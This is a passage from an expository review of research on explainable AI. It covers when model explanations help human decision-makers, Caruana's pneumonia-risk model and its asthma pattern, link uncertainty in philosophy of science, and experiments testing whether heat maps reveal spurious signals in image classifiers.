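| Catches 10% of errors, rejects 20% of right answers | 20 | 160 | 66% |

A reader with no knowledge of the task can't do better than the model's own accuracy of 80%. If she rejects some of its answers, she is as likely to reject a right answer as a wrong one, because her rejections are unrelated to the model's errors. Since most of the model's answers are right, these rejections lower her accuracy.

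The reader who scores 86% knows something useful, since 100 of the 140 answers she rejects are wrong. The reader who scores 66% also has intuitions, but she would do better without them. Only 20 of the 180 answers she rejects are wrong, or 11%, while rejecting answers at random would have given 20%.

In general, if the model's accuracy is *a*, and the reader rejects a share *c* of its errors and a share *r* of its right answers, her final accuracy is

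*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The reader's final answers are more accurate than the model's only if *c*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* is the probability that she rejects a wrong answer, and *r* is the probability that she rejects a right one. She has to be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one if the model is 80% accurate, and more than nineteen times as likely if it is 95% accurate. The knowledge she needs to improve on a model therefore grows quickly as the model gets better.

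### Explanations that contain more than the model

The second theorem holds only if its premises do. One premise is that the explanation contains nothing about the world beyond what is in *g*. This is true of a standard feature attribution, but not of every explanation that developers use.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of explanation in a study of 26 people, who predicted incomes and classified biographies while thinking aloud. Feature-based explanations didn't improve participants' decisions and made them more likely to accept wrong predictions. The other kind showed two similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true label for each. With these, participants relied less on wrong predictions and outperformed both the model and people working alone. The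 size of the benefit is uncertain because the sample was small and most participants had experience with machine learning.

A true label is a fact about *f*, so these explanations fall outside the theorem. Even the alien could use them. If the alien knew that similar texts tend to have similar labels, and saw that the model had mislabelled both of the most similar texts, it could suspect another mistake without reading any of the texts. Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend putting such information into explanations, for example by stating that the model is 90% accurate when a certain word is important to its prediction.

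The premise that the prediction is the best *g* can give can also easily fail in practice, because many systems display less than the model has computed. In the loan example, suppose the officer sees only the word "refuse" and the contributions of the two features. She can add the contributions to the baseline to recover the 38% risk, which takes no knowledge of lending. She then knows that this was a closer call than a 90% risk would have been, which she couldn't tell from the label alone. If she can send only a few cases for a second opinion, this helps her choose which. If the screen had displayed 38% from the start, she would have learned nothing more about the risk from the contributions.

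A language model can violate the same premise by writing out a correct calculation and then stating a different answer. A reader who noticed the mismatch could correct the answer with arithmetic alone.

### Ideal readers and real ones

Both theorems concern a reader who makes perfect use of her information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies the same idealisation to a reader at the opposite extreme from the alien, who knows exactly how inputs, predictions and outcomes are statistically related. She gains nothing from an explanation either, because software computed it from an input and a prediction she has already seen. If she can see every input the model uses, the prediction is redundant too.

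Explanations can help only people who know something relevant but can't extract everything from the raw inputs. Guo and colleagues describe two such people. One reads the inputs imperfectly and finds it easier to work from a few highlighted features than from the whole file. The other has sound beliefs but makes mistakes when turning them into decisions. She can compare the highlighted features with her own sense of what matters and estimate how likely the prediction is to be right. Guo and colleagues agree with Chen, Feng and colleagues that a person with no information at all has no grounds for assessing the prediction or the explanation, and would benefit only if the explanation directly stated something about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

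The advice to accept every prediction assumes that the reader has some reason to think the model is good. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that AI advice can never harm an ideal decision-maker who knows how that advice relates to the truth and to her own judgement. But according to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), even a rational person who is unsure of the AI's quality will struggle to find a rule that makes real use of its predictions and is guaranteed to do better than ignoring them.

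Real readers don't reliably follow a good model even when they know little about the task. Lai and Tan asked people to detect fake hotel reviews, a task on which earlier research had found human performance no better than chance. Their model was right 87% of the time. Showing people its predictions improved their accuracy by about 21% in relative terms, and also telling them how accurate the model was raised the improvement to about 46%. From a baseline of 50%, a 46% improvement gives an accuracy of about 73%, which is below the 87% they would have reached by accepting every prediction.

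Lai and Tan also found that adding an explanation to the prediction improved accuracy about as much as stating the model's accuracy did. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment, they found that heat maps of the important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10), even though random highlights contain no information about the model. Any explanation probably made people more willing to accept the predictions, which helped because the model was usually right but would do harm with a bad model. So although people with poor intuitions did better with an explanation, this may not be a counterexample to the second theorem.

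The theorems also concern a single case, whereas most people who use a model see many. If the alien learned the true topic of each text after sorting it, it could notice that the model is nearly always right when it highlights "basketball" and often wrong when it highlights "court". The alien would then know something about *z* without knowing what either word means.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of learning in 74 published studies. They compared the performance of people working with AI against that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they received both, it did better by 0.30, though the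 interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that a record of the model's successes and failures can partly replace knowledge of the subject.

Knowledge of machine learning may be another partial substitute for domain knowledge. Participants in Chen, Liao and colleagues' study overruled the model because they had a strong opinion about the answer, thought the explanation relied on the wrong features, or believed that AI tends to fail on cases like the one in front of them. A person who knows that models are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data can use the last reason even in fields she knows little about.

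### Intuition is less than expertise

The alien is an extreme case, and we can learn little from the theorem about any other reader. It shows that a reader needs some connection between her beliefs and the model's errors, but not how strong the connection must be or where it comes from. Any adult who reads English has the intuition the alien lacks. Under the theorem, an ordinary belief, such as that people with more education usually earn more, counts as much as a labour economist's training.

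In some tasks, a reader needs very little knowledge to check an answer using its explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) discusses a program that tells people whether a maze has a way out. If the program draws a route, anyone can trace it and check that it doesn't cross a wall. The reader has to know what counts as a valid route, but even a child knows this much about the task. Similarly, someone who asks where Einstein was born can check the answer "Ulm" against a highlighted sentence from a source she trusts.

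Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer like this. In five of the 29 experimental comparisons they list from earlier research, explanations clearly led to complementary performance, and all five allowed verification. Fok and Weld classified the comparisons themselves from published results, so the pattern is suggestive but doesn't test their claim. Many of the failures involved incomes, apartment prices and other subjects on which most people have plenty of intuitions, so having some intuitions is evidently not enough.

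An explanation can mislead a reader about whether the model's answer is correct. If the model makes a mistake for a plausible reason, the explanation looks fine. The model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a reader who notices the bad reason may reject the correct answer. Experts can be misled in both ways.

Guo and colleagues think Fok and Weld's condition is too strict, because a sign that the model is unreliable can be useful even if it doesn't reveal the answer. Suppose an explanation shows a loan officer that the model was trained on few self-employed applicants. She can't tell whether the applicant in front of her will default, but she can give more weight to the accounts he brought. Their objection seems right, though the explanation helps her only because she knows how to read accounts.

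The theorem therefore doesn't show that experts are needed, or even that they would do better than lay people. Whether they would depends on whether their beliefs accurately predict the errors of a particular model. The reader who scored 66% in the table could be an expert whose theories were wrong.

### An experiment with anonymous features

Chen, Feng and colleagues tried to remove people's intuitions in an experiment. They recruited 242 American adults online and asked them to judge whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave an age and a level of education, along with an AI's prediction and the feature that had supposedly mattered most to it. The researchers had written the predictions and explanations themselves, without using a real model.

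The 136 people in the regular group saw the features' names. For the other 106, the researchers replaced the names with "feature A" and "feature B" and the values with numbers such as 0.85, so a participant could see that feature A was high but not that it stood for a master's degree. These participants agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% in the regular group (*p* < 0.001). Chen, Feng and colleagues conclude that people without strong intuitions tend to rely on the AI.

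But the size of the gap depends on the profiles. All eight described people who were either in their twenties with a master's degree or in their late forties with only a middle-school education. Half of the predictions went against what the person's education would suggest, so a participant who ignored the AI and guessed from education alone would have agreed with it half the time, close to the regular group's 54%. If more of the predictions had fit the person's education, the regular group would probably have agreed more often, perhaps more than the anonymous-feature group did.

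The study also measured agreement rather than accuracy, since the people in the profiles were invented and had no true incomes. Chen, Feng and colleagues say that it doesn't directly test the theorems. The ideal reader would accept every prediction from a model she had reason to trust, but the participants without intuitions rejected about 29%. If the model had been 80% accurate and the rejections unrelated to its errors, rejecting that many would have reduced their accuracy to about 62%.

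A comparison within the regular group gives better evidence about explanations. Before the task, 70 participants had said that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. They then saw the AI predict a high income for a young graduate and a low income for an older person with little schooling, with different explanations for the same predictions. They agreed 90.71% of the time when the explanation cited education and 83.57% when it cited age, which made no sense (*p* = 0.017). Since the predictions were identical, the explanation must have caused the difference. This effect was small compared with that of the prediction itself. When the AI predicted a low income for the graduate or a high one for the older person, agreement was 25% or lower, whichever feature the explanation cited.

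### Using old knowledge and gaining new knowledge

Chen, Feng and colleagues describe two ways in which an explanation can still help with a discovery task. It can prompt a reader to use something she already knows. For example, a judge may never have thought about how a risk score treats education until she sees it listed in an explanation as a reason to expect reoffending. She believes that education makes reoffending less likely, so she doubts the prediction. Without the explanation, she could not have applied that belief to this model. She might instead object that a feature is irrelevant, or that nobody should use it, as with a defendant's race. Formally, the explanation changes *H*, and if the changed *H* is correlated with *z*, the reader can catch errors she would otherwise have missed.

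An explanation can also teach the reader something about the task. For example, one dataset contains 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by paid online workers, and an explanation may highlight the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. People who invent a stay tend not to mention a particular street or neighbourhood, so they may name the city instead. Most readers would think the city's name irrelevant, so a reader who works this out has a new idea that she can apply to the next review.

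The same highlighted word could therefore lead one reader to reject a correct prediction because it looked absurd and another to learn from it. Neither can determine from the explanation which reaction is right. The second reader also had to come up with the theory about invented details herself, using what she knew about how people write. The alien would have learned only that another string of symbols goes with a label.

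It is also difficult to teach people deliberately through explanations, although some experts have picked up new concepts from models. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) sets the demanding standard that people who have studied a model's explanations must perform better afterwards than people who studied only examples of inputs and outputs. When the researchers tried to teach people an active learning strategy through explanations, those written by language models weren't yet good enough.

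## From a pattern in the model to a fact about the world

A reader can understand exactly what a model does and still form a false belief about the world. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model to estimate the probability that a patient with pneumonia will die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. People can read this model directly, without a post-hoc explanation. Yet one of its graphs shows a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia.

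### The pneumonia model

The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (about 11%) died. Each patient had 46 features, including age, medical history, pulse, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. The model adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *y* is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, so E[*y*] is the probability of death, and *g* converts it to log-odds. *β*₀ is the baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how much to add for each value of one feature. Logistic regression has the same form, but all its curves are straight lines. The last sum covers pairs of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Software ranked all 1,035 possible pairs and kept ten, so the whole model consists of 56 graphs.

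A patient's score is the baseline plus the value from each graph. A death rate of 11% is about −2.1 in log-odds, so a feature that adds 1 to the score raises an average patient's risk of death from 11% to about 25%.

Caruana and colleagues trained several models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

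| Model | AUC | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | No |
| LogitBoost (trees added in sequence) | 0.849 | No |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | Yes |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 | Yes |

The readable additive models performed best, though the differences are small. Neural networks trained on the same data in the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02, which would make them roughly as good as the best model in the table.

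The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had drawn up, such as ten age bands from 18–39 to 89 and over. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01 because the ranges, though clinically sensible, left out some useful detail.

### Reading the curves

The asthma pattern first appeared in the 1990s, when a program that learned simple rules from pneumonia records produced one linking asthma to lower risk. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about it. They thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tend to admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia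 patients.

Caruana remarks that "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule", and most lay readers would find it odd. But they couldn't easily tell whether it was a data error, a coincidence or a surprising medical fact. The doctors drew on their knowledge of how hospitals treat people with asthma to explain it. Their explanation was an informed judgement, and neither of Caruana's accounts compares the care that patients with and without asthma received.

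The additive model also predicts a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the earlier rules had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, early and aggressive care, but call for further investigation before anyone changes the model.

The heart-rate curve is high for very slow pulses (10 to 30 beats a minute) and very fast ones (125 to 200), and flat from 40 to 120. The dataset has no patients in that middle range, but a doctor could easily take the flat stretch as evidence that all ordinary heart rates are equally safe. For 91% of patients, the recorded heart rate is 0, which means staff didn't measure it or assumed it was normal. A doctor would know that a living patient can't have a pulse of zero, but would need to know the recording convention to understand what the zero means.

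Most of the age curve is easier to follow. Risk is low and steady up to 50, climbs quickly from the late sixties and levels off after 86. A patient of 86 has log-odds of death about 0.62 higher than one under 50, which is nearly double the odds. The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may reflect retirement at around 65, which can change people's activity, their health insurance and how soon they see a doctor. This is plausible, though it doesn't explain the two-year delay. They wonder whether the second occurs because doctors treat patients over 85 differently.

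The jumps may also be due to chance. Caruana and colleagues retrained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and drew error bars showing how much each curve varied. The bars are fairly narrow around 67 and wider from 86 upwards, so the second jump is more likely to be due to chance. They propose training on a different sample to see whether that jump recurs. Someone who knows about American retirement can suggest a reason for a jump, but statistics are needed to check whether the jump is real.

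Other graphs call for different knowledge again.

| Graph | Pattern | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Low risk at 0 and below 30, high risk from 50 to 200 | Zero means unmeasured or assumed normal; high levels can indicate kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding |
| Breathing rate | Low risk at 0 and from 20 to 28, then a steep rise | Zero again stands for a missing value; 16 to 20 breaths a minute is normal |
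| Temperature | Low risk from 36°C to 40°C, at least a full point higher above 41.5°C | Such a high fever often means a serious infection |
| Number of other diseases | Uneven between three and eight | The error bars are wide enough to fit a flat line |
| Age and cancer together | Cancer adds most risk in the youngest adults | Childhood cancers differ from those of later life |

### Editing the model

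An expert who distrusts a graph can delete or redraw it. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push predictions up or down overall. For asthma, Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the graph or redrawing it so that the condition raises risk.

Choosing the right height for the new curve is much harder. Deleting the graph treats asthma as irrelevant, which the doctors didn't believe either. If nearly all the asthmatic patients received prompt care, the data can't show how many would have died without it, so someone has to estimate the number from other research or clinical experience. Heart rate poses a similar problem, because Caruana and colleagues have no data for rates between 40 and 120 and admit that they don't know what risk the model should predict there.

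The usual accuracy test also cannot show whether an edit was right. Caruana points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores well on the test by learning patterns like the one for asthma. The test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a corrected model will probably score worse on them. Judging the correction requires evidence from outside the dataset.

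If developers remove the asthma feature before training, the model could still pick up part of the same pattern from related features, such as wheezing, where a reader would be less likely to notice it. Caruana therefore advises training on all the suspect features first and editing the graphs afterwards.

In the 1990s the researchers could have repaired the neural network's treatment of asthma, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If hospitals had also treated pregnant women aggressively, for example, it might have learned that they were at low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers chose it for use with patients because they could correct the pattern by changing one weight.

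### Association and cause

Caruana describes the unedited pneumonia model as a good one for an insurer. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get, and patients with asthma do die less often under that care. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home wants to know what would happen without hospital care. A doctor who used the same model for that decision could send home the patients who most need to be admitted.

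Suppose that 5% of asthmatic pneumonia patients die when hospitals treat them aggressively, but 25% would die at home (both figures are invented). The model estimates the first number:

P(death | asthma) = 5%

The doctor needs the second:

P(death if sent home | asthma) = 25%

More records of the same kind would make the 5% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't reveal the 25%. The insurer can't rely entirely on the 5% either, because if hospitals began to follow the model and sent asthmatic patients home, more of them would die and the figure would no longer hold.

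The association between asthma and survival is therefore real, but it doesn't show that asthma protects anyone. Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to interpret readable models causally. Their second model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, gives one patient a 93% risk. The six largest contributions all come from drugs, including several for chemotherapy and one for the nausea it causes. Together they add about 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than four. Caruana and colleagues think the doses suggest aggressive treatment of a cancer that may not be responding, whereas a lay reader might conclude that the drugs are making the patient worse. The model contains only the association, and they leave it to human experts to infer the cause.

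### A label and the outcome of interest

The pneumonia model predicts an outcome that people care about, but many models predict a stand-in because the outcome of interest is hard to measure. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm's label was the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

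The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, and race wasn't one of its features. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those enrolled from 18% to 47%. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the excess of illness among Black patients fell by 84%.

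A perfectly faithful feature attribution for this algorithm might have shown that low past spending reduced a patient's score, as one would expect from a model that predicts spending. To see the problem, a reader has to know what the label was and that low spending can be a sign of poor access to care. A health economist would know this, and so might a patient who can't get time off work to see a doctor.

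The asthma pattern was hard to interpret because treatment had changed the outcome, and the heart rate pattern because a number recorded as a heart rate wasn't one. Those problems affect particular features, but a poor choice of label affects every contribution in the model, so an expert can't fix it by redrawing one curve.

### Link uncertainty

Such cases have what the philosopher of science Sullivan calls link uncertainty. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, she defines it as a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to capture. She argues that link uncertainty limits how well people can understand the phenomenon, and that the model's opacity matters much less.

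Her first example is a completely transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, although the rule allows quite mixed neighbourhoods. The model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone. To find out whether it does, researchers needed evidence about how real families choose homes, regardless of whether Schelling used coins or a computer. They collected some only years later.

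Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help doctors understand why they should investigate a particular mole. Another network, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical conditions. The evidence linking the patterns it uses to disease is weaker. Deep Patient did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test does little to distinguish patients who are ill from those who are not. This suggests that for other diseases the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

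The third network classified people as gay or straight from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network can't explain the origins of sexual orientation, however accurate it is.

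If she is right, a better explanation of the third network wouldn't have supported the hormone theory. Only biological and social research could do that. But all three networks are equally opaque, so her comparison shows that the link matters without ruling out that opacity matters too.

### Objections to Sullivan's argument

Räz and Beisbart reject her conclusion about opacity, as Boge and Mosig (2025) report in *Put it to the Test*. They accept that scientists can learn a good deal about a subject from a network they don't understand, for instance by finding new correlations, but deny that this is enough to explain why something happens. If nobody knows which features a network uses or how it combines them, it may be getting the right answers for the wrong reasons, and any explanation built on it would then be wrong.

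The pneumonia study supports part of this objection. The doctors' knowledge of intensive care was the kind of outside evidence Sullivan has in mind, but they had no reason to apply it until a readable rule showed them the pattern. People often have to learn something about the model before they can tell which link to investigate. Sullivan can partly accommodate this, since she agrees that nobody could understand a phenomenon from a complete black box and thinks heat maps can provide enough knowledge of a network to get started.

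Boge and Mosig take a position in between. They give AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of a model with a strong link and little explanatory value. It learned from about 170,000 known structures and predicts new ones very well, but its predictions don't show how a protein folds. So they agree with Räz and Beisbart that evidence for the link isn't enough. However, they think a scientist needs to know only what information a network has extracted from the data, not how it did so.

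Particle physicists trained networks to pick out signals of interest from background data, then gave them extra quantities calculated from the laws of physics. This hardly improved the results. When the researchers statistically removed the same information from the data, performance collapsed. The networks had evidently worked out the quantities for themselves, but the experiments did not show where or how the networks stored them.

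Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, object that "link uncertainty" covers two different failures. The evidence connecting a model to its target may be weak, or the data may not properly represent the target. In her reply, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan largely welcomes the distinction and applies it to the pneumonia network. That network had found a real connection between asthma and survival, so the evidence was sound. But the data represented patients under existing treatment, and the researchers wanted to plan new treatment.

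Shech and Tamir also disagree with Sullivan about which details of a model can be ignored. They say some details never matter, like the colour of ink on a map, while others do, like the way the map connects places. Sullivan replies that relevance always depends on what someone wants to understand. Even the programming language could matter to an engineer who wants to know why a system fails in use.

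Their deeper disagreement is about what a model can help people understand. Sullivan quotes Shech and Tamir as proposing that the target of understanding is the relationships among features in the data, and that expecting the model to supply causes as well is inappropriate. Sullivan considers this too narrow. She agrees that models don't establish causes by themselves, but says they can suggest causal hypotheses for other research to test. For the pneumonia study, the two positions have much the same practical implications. The curve showed an association, the doctors proposed a cause, and confirming it would take further evidence.

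Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that machine-learning models resemble what philosophers call phenomenological models, which describe a regularity accurately without giving the mechanism behind it. On this view, a model's connection to the world is often well supported, but the mechanism remains uncertain. This comparison suits the asthma curve better than the comparison with Schelling's checkerboard, because the pneumonia researchers had data on thousands of patients but no mechanism until the doctors suggested one, while Schelling had a mechanism without data.

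### Making explanations testable

A knowledgeable reader can usually think of a plausible story to fit a curve, such as retirement for the jump at 67. Boge and Mosig compare this with evolutionary "just so stories", in which a biologist can always imagine some use for a trait. They argue that researchers who use a model's explanation to explain something in the world should derive predictions from it that could turn out to be false.

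A good test separates a hypothesis from its rivals. Boge and Mosig adopt a measure of how well a hypothesis *H* explains new evidence *E*, given what people already know:

power = [P(*H* | *E*) − P(*H* | not *E*)] / [P(*H* | *E*) + P(*H* | not *E*)]

The score runs from 1, when *H* fully explains *E*, to −1, when *H* would have explained the absence of *E*. Ideal evidence scores close to 1 for one hypothesis and close to −1 for its rival.

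To apply this to asthma, let *H* be the doctors' view that prompt care saved the patients. A rival hypothesis, invented here for illustration, is that something about asthma, or the drugs people take for it, protects against pneumonia. Both explain the curve equally well, so the curve gives no reason to prefer either. But they make different predictions about asthmatic patients who received only ordinary care. The doctors' view predicts a higher death rate among them than among other patients with ordinary care, and the rival predicts a lower one.

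Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and a higher death rate has a 90% chance of appearing if the doctors are right and a 10% chance if the rival hypothesis is right. Finding a higher death rate would raise the probability of the doctors' hypothesis to 0.9, and not finding one would lower that probability to 0.1. The explanatory power of the doctors' hypothesis is then (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8, and the rival's is −0.8.

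Those figures are probably too generous. Doctors might have given ordinary care to the asthmatic patients who seemed least ill, few of whom would have died under either hypothesis. To design a fair test, researchers would have to know how doctors choose whom to admit, and compare patients who were equally ill on arrival. They therefore need domain knowledge to plan the test as well as to think of the explanation.

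Boge and Mosig discuss three studies that went at least some way towards this. In the first, a network classified images of tissue as cancerous or healthy, and a heat map highlighted the regions that most influenced its classification. The researchers hypothesised that these regions contained tumour. They stained the tissue sample itself instead of looking at the same image again, and the results agreed with the map. This was a real test of what the network had detected, but it revealed nothing new about cancer.

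Another network identified tumours with a DNA-repair defect that helps doctors predict whether immune therapy will work. Its heat maps highlighted mucus-filled regions, which pathologists already linked to the defect. Boge and Mosig note that this interpretation relied almost entirely on existing knowledge. The maps were consistent with the accepted mechanism but yielded no new prediction that could test it.

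They consider the third study the most successful. Chemists trained models to distinguish compounds that act on two biological targets from those that act on one. Shapley values showed that some models relied on a caffeine structure in the compounds, which suggested that this structure was responsible for the double action. The chemists then found an earlier, independent study of different caffeine compounds that also acted on both targets.

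This is encouraging, but another result from the study complicates the causal claim. A few compounds in the data contained the caffeine structure but acted on only one target, and the models misclassified nearly all of them. These mistakes are good evidence that the models relied on the caffeine structure, and also evidence that the structure isn't always enough to produce the double action. As a stronger test, Boge and Mosig suggest gathering a large, varied group of chemicals with the caffeine structure and another without it, then measuring how often the chemicals in each group act on both targets.

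## Recognising that a model relies on an irrelevant signal

The pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a low risk because of the care they received. Models also pick up patterns that come only from the way people collected the data. Suppose one hospital's tag appears on every hand X-ray of a child who hasn't reached puberty, and on no others. A model meant to assess bone maturity can recognise these children by the tag rather than by their bones. It will score well until someone tests it on X-rays from a hospital that doesn't use the tag.

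The tag is a spurious signal, an input pattern that predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use a similar definition in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* and add that domain expertise is "ultimately required for adjudicating that a signal is spurious".

### Why the model alone can't settle the question

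A bone-age model might use two yes-or-no features of equal weight: whether the growth plates in the hand are open, and whether the image has a tag. Swapping the two column headings would leave every weight and prediction the same, but the irrelevant feature would be in the other column. A program given only the numbers would have to give the same answer both times, so it would be wrong at least once. Identifying the irrelevant feature requires someone who knows that growth plates close as children mature and that a tag shows only which hospital took the X-ray.

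Adding the training data doesn't solve the problem. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for text classifiers, treats the link between a label *y* and an attribute *a* as spurious if

P(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ P(*Y* = *y*)

In words, the label is either more common or less common when the attribute is present. Taken literally, this condition covers every useful feature, including open growth plates, but it can still serve as a first filter. The method then tests which of these attributes the model relies on, but a person has to decide which ones it shouldn't use.

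*Bias in the Shadows* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that some detection methods assume shortcuts are easier to learn than relevant features. Whether that is true depends on the subject. For example, dark pigment is a real warning sign of melanoma and is probably easy for a model to learn.

The same signal can be relevant to one task and irrelevant to another. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes models for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert after they have found the problem. Such a model could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. But the drains would be a relevant signal for a hospital that wanted to count its treated cases.

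### An experiment with planted signals

A program can measure how strongly a model relies on a signal that someone has already named. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of measurement to create models with known faults. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. To check that a model had learned the signal, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes and counted how many moved to the chosen class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved whichever signal was added.

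They then tested whether explanations could reveal the fault, using four kinds of heat map, TCAV (which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept chosen by a person) and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For the heat maps, they calculated three main scores, each based on how similar two images look.

| Score | What it compares | Meaning of a high score |
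|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | The map locates the signal |
| Unknown signal | The faulty and normal models' maps of images without the signal | The faulty model looks normal |
| False alarm | The faulty and normal models' maps of images with the signal | The normal model looks faulty |

By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

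| Heat map | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps located the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but none located the blur. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag, but its maps for the faulty and normal models looked the most alike.

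Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a signal the reader doesn't know about. For the tag, the scores alone are weaker evidence for this than the conclusion suggests. Three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity, so the faulty model's maps did differ from the normal model's. However, someone inspecting a model usually has no normal version to compare it with, and wouldn't know what the difference meant.

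Explanation maps can mislead even a reader who knows about the tag. On the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared both models' maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. With the plain gradient method, the faulty model scored 0.71 and the normal model, which ignored the tag, scored 0.76. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the model used the tag.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it missed the blur even then. The researchers also tested the regions of the hand X-rays that a radiologist inspects to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for these regions didn't differ detectably between the faulty and normal models. A bone specialist could have chosen only sensible concepts and still missed the tag, because knowing about bones doesn't mean knowing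 how hospitals label X-rays.

The ranking of training images worked only if the researchers started with an image that contained the signal. They could then see that the most influential training images contained it too.

### What 200 people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

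| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
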